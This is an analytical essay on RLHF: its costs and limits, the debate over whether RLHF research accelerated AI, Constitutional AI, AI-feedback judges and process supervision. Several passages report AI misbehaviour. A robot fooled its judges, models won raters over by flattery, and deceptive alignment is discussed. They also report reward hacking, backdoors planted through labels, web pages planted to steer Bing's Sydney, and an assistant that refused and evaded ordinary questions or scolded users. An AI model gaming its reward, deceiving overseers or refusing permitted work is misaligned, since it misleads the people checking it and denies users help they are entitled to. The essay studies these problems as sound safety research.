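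Whether the tax was positive or negative therefore depended on the customer. By Leike's computing-power measure, it was strongly negative for most of what OpenAI's customers wanted, such as drafting text and brainstorming, but it would have been slightly positive for a customer who only wanted French translated into English. Ouyang and colleagues call RLHF a "low-tax alignment technique", which seems fair for a general-purpose product. The main evidence comes from OpenAI's own contractors, who judged responses to prompts from its own users, although a second group of labellers who had produced none of the training data gave similar judgments.

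The safety gains were less clear. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction it produced no fewer, and when told to be toxic it produced far more. It did no better on tests of social bias. During training, the researchers asked labellers to put helpfulness first, even when a user requested something harmful, and left refusals for later work. The main gain was a model that followed instructions better, which was both an alignment result and a product improvement. The researchers acknowledged that this also made misuse easier.

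It is also uncertain how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the version trained only on example answers about 73 per cent of the time, so the later stages clearly helped. Yet OpenAI also sold strong models trained without them. Scale, a data company quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, said that one of OpenAI's 2022 models, text-davinci-002, learned by imitating demonstrations and highly rated outputs, and that only its successor, text-davinci-003, was a true RLHF model. Replying to comments on his post, Christiano judged the difference between the two models to be real but modest. Disagreement about how much of ChatGPT's success to credit to RLHF is central to the dispute over the method's net effect.

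### How other developers got the method

Other developers could learn the algorithm from the papers. Between 2017 and 2022, OpenAI's researchers published the loss function, the penalty, the dataset sizes, the instructions for labellers and many of their mistakes. DeepMind did not need to wait for publication because its staff had helped write the first paper.

The released code and data covered much less. The 2019 code worked only with a small 124-million-parameter model and came with some of the human labels. In 2020 the researchers released 64,832 comparisons of summaries, along with code for running their 1.3-billion-parameter models. A company that wanted a chatbot could study these, but it still had to hire and train people to judge conversations. Other groups later made this step easier. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) cites OpenAssistant, a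 project to open up alignment data to more developers, and BeaverTails, a set of human preferences meant for safety training.

Experienced staff also carried the method to competitors. Irving went to DeepMind. Amodei, who co-authored the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers, left to co-found Anthropic, as did Tom Brown, who had worked on the first two. A footnote in the InstructGPT paper lists its co-author Amanda Askell as already at Anthropic. By 2022 Anthropic was publishing its own work on training assistants with human feedback. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, one critic commenting on Christiano's post claimed that Anthropic was the only other lab with its own RLHF pipeline, and that it hardly counted as an independent case because so many of its employees had come from OpenAI. As an outsider, the critic may not have known about work inside other companies.

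By July 2023 the method had spread much further. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described it as the central method for fine-tuning the most advanced language models, naming OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat as examples. This was six years after the first paper on the method, less than three years after the summarisation work, sixteen months after the InstructGPT paper and eight months after ChatGPT. Most of the visible adoption came after ChatGPT had shown that customers wanted the result. This timing doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused the adoption, because the underlying models were improving over the same period and rivals may have started their own projects earlier.

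Later research reduced the work involved. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), follows from the formula for the best model given above. If that model multiplies each original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then the reward must equal

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

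The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. A developer can therefore put this expression into the pairwise loss and train the language model on the comparisons without a reinforcement learning stage. Another method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, needs only a judgement of whether a single output is desirable, rather than a comparison of two. These simpler methods matter most to developers with few staff, who are also less likely to have a safety team. They are just as useful to a developer who cares only about making its model more helpful.

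### What RLHF leaves unsolved

Sharing a safety method raises the minimum level of safety across developers only as far as the method works, and RLHF has well-known gaps. Casper and colleagues list many of them and separate those that better practice could fix from those that would require something other than RLHF.

The first group includes the difficulty of choosing and supervising labellers. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time, and to save money, most comparisons were judged by only one labeller each. The labellers were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. The model therefore learned the preferences of a small group, as Ouyang and colleagues point out. Casper and colleagues cite findings that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF,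 though the cause remains unclear. A malicious labeller could also plant a backdoor by rewarding harmful behaviour whenever a certain phrase appears. Nobody yet knew how practical such an attack would be.

The deeper problems come from relying on human approval itself. People often cannot tell whether a difficult answer is right. In one study that Casper and colleagues describe, evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with unlimited time. People also overlooked security flaws in code written with an AI assistant. The reward model learns what people approve of, so training favours an answer that looks good over a correct one that does not. For example, a robotic hand was supposed to grasp an object, but the people judging it saw only a flat image, and it learned to move between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be reaching for the object.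 Casper and colleagues class this case as fixable, since a better view would have helped. A language model can do something similar by sounding confident or by agreeing with the person rating it.

These failures will probably get worse as systems become more capable, because their work becomes harder to check. RLHF also gives no direct view of a system's aims, so it does not address deceptive alignment. As of 2023, models trained with it still made up facts and leaked private information, and users found ways around their restrictions. Casper and colleagues recommended using RLHF as one of several layers of protection and asked companies to disclose more about how they used it.

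In 2025 and 2026 human comparisons are one part of a longer training process, alongside feedback from AI systems and rewards for answers that a program can check. Researchers are still trying to improve how human comparisons are used. *PAWS* (2026) asks people to compare short segments of behaviour, as the 2017 experiments did, because they cannot reliably compare long ones. It then trains the system on whole segments instead of scoring each step separately. *SP3O* (2026) also uses short segments but drops the reward model. It estimates from people's choices how much better one segment is than another and updates the system directly. Both papers deal with systems that act step by step, and neither shows how much frontier developers still rely on human comparisons for their largest models. Comparing long sequences will become a bigger problem for those developers as they build agents that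 work for hours without supervision, because a person would have to compare hours of work instead of two short answers.

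## Did RLHF research do more harm than good?

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defending his part in developing RLHF. Some people who worried about AI risk believed that he and his colleagues had made AI easier to sell and so brought dangerous systems closer. The longest reply came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared. Over several weeks of comments, the two quantified their disagreement and nearly agreed on one of the numbers.

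Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, largely agrees with Habryka. Ngo worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, and he includes himself among the people who were too slow to object. He criticizes alignment researchers for justifying their work with guesses about what would otherwise have happened, because such guesses are hard to check and easy to adjust to support whatever one already wants to do. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world.

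### Whether harder research needed RLHF first

Christiano thinks researchers had to build RLHF, the simple method, before they could make progress on better ones. Warning that RLHF would fail on some speculative problem convinces few people if nobody has built RLHF or seen the problem. More ambitious proposals, such as debate and recursive reward modelling, also need the same machinery because they learn a reward from expensive human judgments. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, people use AI assistants to help them evaluate another system's work.

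Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to supervise AI systems whose work is hard to check, similarly argued in a 2026 reply to Ngo that if debate seemed to work and nobody had tried plain RLHF, researchers could not tell whether the improvement came from the debate or only from the human labels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field and a frequent critic of this style of research, praised the 2020 summarisation paper when it came out for measuring how far the summariser could be optimised against the reward model before its summaries got worse. When a commenter mentioned this praise, Ngo said it moved him a little towards seeing RLHF as a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

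The harder methods took much longer to pay off than Christiano had hoped. He had expected debate and related ideas to give interesting results on models the size of Curie, the second-largest in the GPT-3 family, and he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Most of the follow-up work did not go well on GPT-3 either. Researchers could have waited for somebody else to build RLHF and worked on approaches better suited to small models. Christiano calls this the most compelling argument against the work having had much impact. Ngo goes further and says the next step after RLHF more or less never happened. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research, and neither got very far.

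Other critics think RLHF made alignment research harder by hiding the symptoms of problems it does not solve. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without it. He adds that they can train a model on the judgments of weak overseers and have stronger ones check the results, which gives them realistic examples of a system misleading its overseers. He doubts that leaving superficial problems unfixed would have forced anyone to look for deeper solutions, since a company that ran into them would add RLHF later.

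### How much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT

Christiano argued in the post that RLHF added little to what companies could sell, so it cannot have sped them up much. He wrote that training by imitation alone worked nearly as well, and that cruder fixes could deal with many of the obvious problems. Habryka was baffled to read this so soon after ChatGPT came out, since he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

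Christiano pointed to causes other than RLHF for ChatGPT's impact. The underlying model had improved a good deal since GPT-3. Ordinary users could easily try ChatGPT and talk to it directly, whereas earlier models mostly served developers. Most people had also not noticed how good language models had become, so ChatGPT shocked them. He thought a version trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that the public would have noticed the progress by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT.

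The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between text-davinci-002 and its successor, text-davinci-003, for which OpenAI added reinforcement learning. Christiano thought the difference was modest. One commenter, who had used OpenAI's models most days for about a year, saw the big jump earlier, between the basic GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. Another had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 and found it unimpressive, then tried ChatGPT on its release day and thought it was clearly better at conversation.

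These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI may have changed other things between 002 and 003, and the jump from GPT-3 to 002 combined a better underlying model with fine-tuning. More importantly, 002 already depended on human feedback, because people had rated the answers it learned to copy. Comparing it with 003 therefore tests the value of only one stage of RLHF, and doesn't show what OpenAI's products would have looked like without five years of research on how to train models on human judgments.

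Ngo relies on a different result, that labellers preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. He takes the larger model to have had supervised fine-tuning, meaning training on example answers, which would make this strong evidence against imitation. But it was the original GPT-3, which had no such training. Labellers also preferred InstructGPT to a version trained only on examples, which is better evidence and shows a solid advantage, though far from a hundredfold one. The researcher Beth Barnes suggested that InstructGPT had probably overfitted to its labellers' tastes, and Ngo accepted that correcting for this could shrink the effect considerably. Similar verdicts from OpenAI's second group of labellers somewhat reduce that concern.

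A company with a reputation to protect may care more about a chatbot's worst failures than its average quality. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in February 2023, called itself Sydney and became hostile towards some users. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that, if so, RLHF was the difference between a chatbot a company could sell and one it couldn't. He offered to bet that Sydney would still fail much more badly than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to repair it with more supervised training alone.

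Sydney's behavior had other possible explanations. It repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had RLHF. Microsoft may just have trained Sydney badly. Sydney could also search the web, and users tried to plant pages there that would steer its answers. Ngo presents Sydney's lack of RLHF as a fact, but in the 2023 exchange it was Gwern's guess.

One commenter, who admitted to being pretty uninformed, suggested that RLHF helps a little to produce good answers and more to prevent bad ones. That would fit both the modest gap between the two davinci models and the trouble with Sydney. It would also mean that Christiano was roughly right about typical quality, while Habryka was right about what made companies willing to release a chatbot. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has since said of his own company's experience, "You needed RLHF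 to build a real chatbot."

### Whether somebody else would have built it

Habryka argued that RLHF was not inevitable, citing how few competitors had it. He wrote that GPT-3 had been out for a year and a half (in fact nearly two and a half years) and that only Anthropic, with its former OpenAI staff, had followed. He overlooked DeepMind, which had trained a chatbot called Sparrow with RLHF in 2022. But this exception supports his argument, because Irving, who led the work on Sparrow, had come from OpenAI. Hassabis told an interviewer that he had not expected the approach to work, because using reinforcement learning alone "seemed too easy".

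Christiano thought OpenAI would have built ChatGPT without him. He believed it came from the team of John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after the success of GPT-3. Christiano argued that Schulman would have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might not have pursued RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it was removing a commercial bottleneck. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

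According to Ngo, Schulman's team was working in 2021 on WebGPT, a model that could look up information online, and Schulman described it partly as an alignment project because a model that can check facts may be more honest. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. A researcher who was on the team around then described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

Alignment researchers had leading roles in building the chatbots of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Each could reason that somebody else would build one anyway, but the most likely person to do so was a former colleague with the same worries. Ngo calls this a "colossal coordination failure". Whether the work was inevitable therefore depends on who we suppose had refused to do it. If Christiano alone had refused, Irving or Schulman would probably have done it before long. If all of them had refused, the delay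 would have been longer, though probably not indefinite, given how much money was at stake. Christiano thought that without RLHF, cruder methods would most likely have worked just as well.

According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies develop language models, RLHF and similar techniques have become the standard way to align a model after its initial training. This wide use shows that the method is valuable to companies, but not how long they would have taken to find it by themselves.

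Defending RLHF research as inevitable is also awkward, because if competitors would have built RLHF at the same time anyway, the research did almost no good as well as almost no harm. Habryka remembered people arguing, before ChatGPT, that RLHF work was valuable because it probably would not happen without them. He objected to hearing afterwards that it had been bound to happen. A commenter on Ngo's post calls the general version of this accounting fraud, in which people count the good effects of their work as their own and the bad effects as inevitable.

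Christiano defends the research on the grounds of timing. He says he always expected RLHF to arrive, and that doing it early was valuable because it let researchers start sooner on what came next. His team did the work before it mattered much commercially, and companies would have done it later, once it did. On this account, the research could have gained several years for alignment while bringing the commercial product forward by much less. The logic is sound, but it requires those early years to have been productive, and Christiano concedes that the methods he hoped to build on RLHF mostly did not work on the models of the time.

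### Turning ten billion dollars into weeks

Habryka first estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra research investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought this "totally unreasonable" and asked how much money was going into AI overall.

Habryka guessed that AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the total could vary by about half, depending on market conditions and on which products took off. He attributed half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, to products. $10 billion is 8 to 20 per cent of that, which seemed about right to him for the most successful AI product in years.

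Once Christiano realised how broadly Habryka was counting, he was "probably happy to agree" that ChatGPT had raised total investment by 2 to 5 per cent. Another commenter thought Habryka's total was far too high, since four large companies spending $50 billion each would have to hire about 55,000 people apiece. The commenter suggested something closer to $50 billion for all four. If start-ups still received $100 billion, the $10 billion attributed to ChatGPT would then be about 7 per cent of the total. Habryka later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, after analysts reported that no consumer product had ever grown so fast.

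The two men disagreed more about how much the money would speed up artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Christiano guessed that 2 to 5 per cent more investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka put the delay at 8 to 16 weeks. He expected much of the new money to go directly into building AGI, so he counted it three to five times as heavily as ordinary AI investment. Applying that multiplier to Christiano's range gives 3 to 20 weeks, which includes Habryka's whole range, so this one assumption could account for most of the gap.

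These ranges estimate the effect of ChatGPT's release as a whole, not just RLHF's part in it. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had nearly the same effect without RLHF.

Christiano's estimate for his own work is separate and much smaller. In a footnote added to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* long after publication, he guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on both RLHF and early language models, put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent during that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is about four days, but he called them wild guesses. They also cover one person's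 work, while Habryka was judging a method that many people had developed.

The dispute over the numbers reflects a more general disagreement about how technology develops. Christiano thinks fundamentals such as better models and cheaper computing decide most of it, while Habryka gives more weight to particular events. Christiano objected that if every event mattered as much as Habryka claimed, their effects would add up to far more than the total variation in investment. But independent effects partly cancel out. A hundred independent events that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical swing of $100 billion rather than $1 trillion, because the squares of the effects add (100 × 10² = 100²).

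Habryka was more worried about the number of competitors than about a few weeks of faster AI progress. He expected regulation to be harder to pass with Google and Microsoft both racing, and he considered both companies less careful than the existing AGI labs. Others in the thread replied that big companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and that a sudden shock might make the public more willing to regulate AI. Nobody estimated the effect of the added competition, but it could easily outweigh a few weeks of faster progress, since in race models extra competitors can cancel the benefit of a cheaper safety method.

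### The overhang argument

Christiano had another reason not to regret the speed-up. He argued that holding back RLHF would have created an overhang, a stock of unused potential that developers can exploit all at once. People would have underestimated language models for longer, so progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt when they found out. Companies would have started scaling up later and from lower spending. He would rather the training runs for the first transformative systems cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because spending has less room to grow quickly from the higher figure. He also expects most useful safety work to happen once systems are close to being dangerous, so he values time at that stage more than time earlier.

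Suppose AI research has 100 units of computing power in 2030 and 200 in 2031, and getting from the first dangerous systems to vastly more capable ones takes 200 units. If the first dangerous systems arrive at the start of 2030, this stage takes 18 months, using all of the computing power for 2030 and half of that for 2031. If they arrive a year later, it takes 12 months. With the earlier start, the vastly more capable systems arrive six months sooner, but safety researchers also get six more months to work with dangerous systems before then.

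If the early start also leads investors to pay for more chips, so that there are already 200 units in 2030, the stage takes only 12 months. It ends a full year sooner, and safety researchers gain nothing. The overhang argument therefore gets weaker as a breakthrough attracts more money. If Habryka is right about the effect of ChatGPT on investment, the argument is much weaker in the case where Christiano needs it most.

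Ngo attacks the argument on similar grounds. He says that people tend to choose which input to AI progress they want to speed up, then assume that another will limit progress later. They usually assumed the limit would be the supply of chips, but investment in hardware has since risen sharply. He cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39 per cent of real economic growth in the United States in the first nine months of 2025. He also says that several safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility of a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms on existing chips. Ngo thinks that anyone who expects this can no longer defend speeding up AI as a way of using up spare hardware.

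One commenter defended the argument even in that case. With fewer chips, software would also improve more slowly, so an early start would still be better. The commenter conceded that impressive products may attract more investment in hardware, which could undermine the point. Another replied that the self-improvement now looks likely to overlap with the period when hardware spending grows fastest, which would make the earlier speed-up about as badly timed as possible. Marks, who defends much of Christiano's other reasoning, thinks the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect. Christiano claimed only that the effect cancels most of the benefit of slowing down, so even by his account, speeding up does some harm.

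### What the estimates imply

The worked example, with its risks of 12 per cent for the rival and 4 per cent for the careful developer, lets us compare these lost weeks with the benefit. Companies have adopted RLHF so widely that *p*, the chance of adoption, is close to 1. RLHF then removes about 11.5*c* percentage points of risk (0.12 × 0.96 × *c*), where *c* is the fraction by which it cuts the rival's risk. If each lost month adds half a point of risk, RLHF has to cut the rival's risk by about 1 per cent for every lost week to break even. If each lost month adds two points, close to Gan's figure for labs racing at full speed, the cut has to be about 4 per cent per week.

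| Estimate | Time lost | Cut in the rival's risk needed at 0.5 points a month | Cut needed at 2 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, his own work in 2017–2020 | a few days (4 here) | 0.6% | 2% |
| Christiano, the ChatGPT release | 1–4 weeks | 1–4% | 4–16% |
| Habryka, half of ChatGPT's impact | 4–8 weeks | 4–8% | 16–32% |
| Habryka, the ChatGPT release | 8–16 weeks | 8–16% | 32–64% |

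RLHF would have been worthwhile on nearly all of these estimates if it cut the rival's risk by 30 per cent, as the method in the worked example does, but on only a minority of them if it cut the risk by 1 per cent. The result depends mostly on *c*, but neither Christiano nor Habryka put a number on it. They argued at length about the harm RLHF did and hardly discussed the size of its benefit.

Marks sees the same gap in Ngo's history. He accepts that alignment research has made AI more valuable commercially, but thinks Ngo assumes its benefits were close to zero. He argues that present systems could cause a great deal of havoc but mostly refrain, and that they write out much of their reasoning in language people can monitor. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but thinks most of this was luck. He also thinks nobody can reliably weigh the harms and benefits as Marks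 wants, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise.

Irving, who has since left DeepMind for the British government's AI Security Institute, seems to have felt the same difficulty as a lab researcher. In a passage that Ngo quotes, he writes that he had hoped the safety benefits of technical work in labs would outweigh the risk of speeding up AI. He still thinks the arguments for that view are correct in many cases, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

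Christiano's defence also limits how large *c* can be. If imitation would have served companies nearly as well as RLHF, it would probably have made their models nearly as well behaved. He also thinks people overestimate how much RLHF changes behaviour compared with the alternatives. The direct harm and the direct benefit would then both be small, and most of the case for the research would depend on later methods, including those that replace some human judges with AI systems.

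## AI feedback and step-by-step grading: two later methods

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, the best-known method of replacing human judges. It keeps most of RLHF but has a language model decide which of two answers is less harmful, guided by a short list of written principles. Five months later, OpenAI argued for grading every step of a model's reasoning instead of only its final answer. Both companies gave safety as a reason and reported that the safer method also worked better, a combination that had helped RLHF spread.

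### Written principles instead of human labels

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wanted AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, because they expected models to match or exceed human ability in some areas. They also wanted to improve on Anthropic's earlier RLHF-trained assistant, which refused many controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. It behaved this way because the crowdworkers who rated it had rewarded evasive answers. They also objected that RLHF obscures what a model is being trained to do, because nobody can work out the combined effect of tens of thousands of human labels, even when a company releases them.

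The method starts from a model trained only to be helpful, which will assist with almost anything. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then prompt the model to point out what is harmful in its answer, and it replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. They then prompt it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against hacking. The model critiqued and rewrote its answer four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, each time under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. People wrote about 42,000 of the prompts, and a language model wrote the rest. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the underlying model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones so that it would stay useful.

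In the next stage, the new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model answers a multiple-choice question about which is better under a principle written by people. One principle favours the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probability that the feedback model gives to each option becomes the label. The rest of the training is ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model learns about harm from roughly 183,000 AI judgments and about helpfulness from 135,000 human ones.

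The feedback model was more accurate when it reasoned in writing before choosing, but it also became very overconfident. Under RLHF's pairwise formula, a label of 99 per cent trains the reward model to score two answers 4.6 points apart, while a label of 60 per cent trains it to score them only 0.4 apart. The researchers therefore limited the labels to between 40 and 60 per cent. Without that limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme answers.

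Crowdworkers then compared 24 versions of the assistants in about 18,000 trials. Among the assistants trained on human feedback, the more helpful versions were also more harmful. Those trained with AI feedback were less harmful at any given level of helpfulness and almost never evasive. Anthropic (2023) later presented this as an improvement in both helpfulness and harmlessness.

The comparison somewhat favoured the new method. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, but the RLHF assistant was trained on earlier labels, from when workers simply picked the more harmless answer. New human labels collected under the new instructions might therefore have achieved part of the improvement. Too much training produced an assistant that scolded users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The written critiques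 were often wrong, and the largest models improved their answers almost as much without them.

Bai and colleagues also warned that their method could be used for harm as well as good. It helps developers train a model to behave however they want, and the rewriting stage is especially accessible because it needs no reinforcement learning. The method also lets a company release a system that people have hardly observed.

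### What rivals used AI feedback for

Anthropic was not far ahead of other developers. Bai and colleagues cite several earlier or simultaneous papers on models that criticise their own output, including one from Leike's team at OpenAI, and call the methods very similar to their own rewriting stage. Even without the paper, other companies would probably have begun using models as judges fairly soon, because human labelling is expensive. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* notes that reviewing even a fraction of a model's outputs takes more time and money than many researchers have. A method that cuts this expense helps poorly funded developers most, so any spillover would mainly have helped lagging developers gain on the leaders.

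*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (April 2026) calls reinforcement learning from AI feedback "a major new trend in AI alignment". Few companies describe their training in enough detail to show what they use it for, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek does in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the reasoning model of the same name. To train a reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had its earlier model V3 compare pairs of answers. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear average preference. The judge's instructions cover accuracy, relevance, brevity and, where appropriate, creativity, but don't mention harm. DeepSeek used AI feedback to judge helpfulness, the half that improves the product, whereas Anthropic had used it to judge harm and kept human labels for helpfulness.

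DeepSeek trained a separate reward model for safety on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe under written guidelines. It also runs a filter on its own service. When a conversation contains certain keywords, V3 checks it against 11 written standards, and the service can withdraw the answer. These standards look much like a constitution, although this doesn't establish that DeepSeek got the idea from Anthropic.

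R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2 per cent of DeepSeek's own 1,120 test questions without the filter and 8.5 per cent with it, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The filtered version also refused 27.3 per cent of the questions. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with whatever filters Anthropic applies, gave unsafe answers to 10.7 per cent and refused only 3.6 per cent. DeepSeek released R1's parameters, so anyone can run a copy without the filter. DeepSeek recommends that others build a similar one but can't make them.

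The Chinese team behind the Kimi models is another example. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) lists it among the groups that have a model score answers against a rubric, a set of criteria written by people or another model. A rubric is similar to a constitution, but it can reward a well-organised essay as easily as a refusal to explain how to make a poison. Some academic work keeps to the original purpose. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), for example, uses AI to turn a constitution into a rubric and to score answers against it. Other researchers get the principles by consulting the public or by having a model infer them from existing human labels.

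In the worked example, *p* should therefore be the chance that a rival uses AI feedback to reduce harm. The spillover depends on the chance that the rival uses AI feedback at all, which is larger. On the public evidence, AI labelling has spread widely as a way to save money, but only developers that chose to write safety into their criteria have gained the safety benefit.

An AI judge can also introduce biases of its own. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the AI's preferences as a stand-in for human ones, so any bias in the judge distorts the training objective. Even a slight bias can matter. Suppose people are indifferent between a long and a short answer, but the judge picks the long one 60 per cent of the time. The reward gap is then about 0.4, and with a penalty strength β of 0.1, the optimal model's odds of giving the long answer rather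 than the short one would be about 58 times what they were before training. DeepSeek guarded against length bias by making the preferred and rejected answers in its data similar in length. It also used its preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage, because using them for longer encouraged reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

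Outsiders cannot tell how much the training of the largest closed models depends on AI judges, or what criteria those judges use. They also can't always tell from a model's behaviour whether its developer adopted a competitor's method, because the model can pick up some of the competitor's trained manner from text in its training data. DeepSeek found that the web pages used to train V3 contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, although it says it did not add any intentionally.

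### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

A model that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes has the right answer and a false idea about fractions. If its developer rewards only correct answers, training will reinforce the false idea. This is outcome supervision. Process supervision grades each step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, writes the two kinds of reward roughly as

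$$R_{\text{outcome}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad R_{\text{process}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

where *T* is the number of steps and *r*ₜ is the grade for step *t*, given the steps before it. Outcome rewards are cheap wherever a program can check the answer, but they do not show which step went wrong. Process rewards do, though they take more work to collect.

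The safety argument for process supervision is that a system rewarded only for results may learn to get them in ways nobody would approve of. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, including Irving, compared the two approaches on primary-school maths problems. Both gave about the same share of correct answers, but process supervision needed less data and led to fewer right answers reached by wrong reasoning.

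*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2024), first released by OpenAI in May 2023, repeated the comparison with harder problems, a stronger model and many more labels. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition-style problems from the MATH dataset, and people marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. They stopped at the first mistake, so labeling a solution took about as much work as judging it as a whole. To get more informative labels, the researchers mostly chose solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. In a smaller experiment, this kind of selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

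The reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. If it gives each of ten steps a 98 per cent chance, the solution scores 0.82. If one of them drops to 20 per cent, the score falls to 0.17. The model ranked up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and its top-ranked solutions were correct 78.2 per cent of the time. The figure was 72.4 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers, and 69.6 per cent for taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent American school exams and maths competitions, the figures were 72.9, 63.8 and 61.3 per cent, in the same order.

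The outcome-based reward model was trained on about ten times as much data as the process-based one, but without the careful selection of misleading solutions used for the other. The researchers therefore ran a second comparison on much smaller models, changing only the type of grading and using their best reward model in place of human labellers. Process supervision did better than outcome supervision at every quantity of data they tried.

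They concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, and hoped this would encourage companies to adopt it. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) made the same case to a wider audience and acknowledged that nobody knew whether the result would hold in other subjects. A commenter on a LessWrong post that reproduced the announcement under the same title objected that the experiments were about improving capabilities and connected to safety only by analogy.

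The design of the experiment supports the objection. Lightman and colleagues chose not to train the model that wrote the solutions on the step grades. They tested only whether a reward model could pick a correct solution from a large pile, so the experiment could not show whether step grades make a model reason in ways that people endorse or prevent it from exploiting its reward. The tax was also not negative in every respect. The paper measures one of the three kinds of tax in Leike's classification, lost performance. Development became more expensive, because the steps needed human labels, while a computer can check the final answers in MATH for almost nothing.

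OpenAI paid for the step labels and published them as a dataset, PRM800K, along with its instructions for labellers. The dataset contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. This was much more than OpenAI had released with InstructGPT, and it removed what Lightman and colleagues called a "significant barrier to entry".

### What other researchers kept

Human labels were the expensive part of the method, and researchers soon found ways to do without them. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), two influential successors, Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, estimate the quality of a step from how often solutions that continue from it succeed. A model finishes the same partial solution many times, and a program counts the correct answers. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed from the end of the third step but only one of 16 from the end of the fourth, the fourth step was probably a mistake.

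These grades no longer serve most of the original safety purpose. A step now scores well because it tends to lead to the right answer, whether or not a person would accept the reasoning. Reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes would again get full marks. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) presents another way to learn step grades from final answers alone, based on the principle that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest step. This method is again meant to avoid the expense of human annotation.

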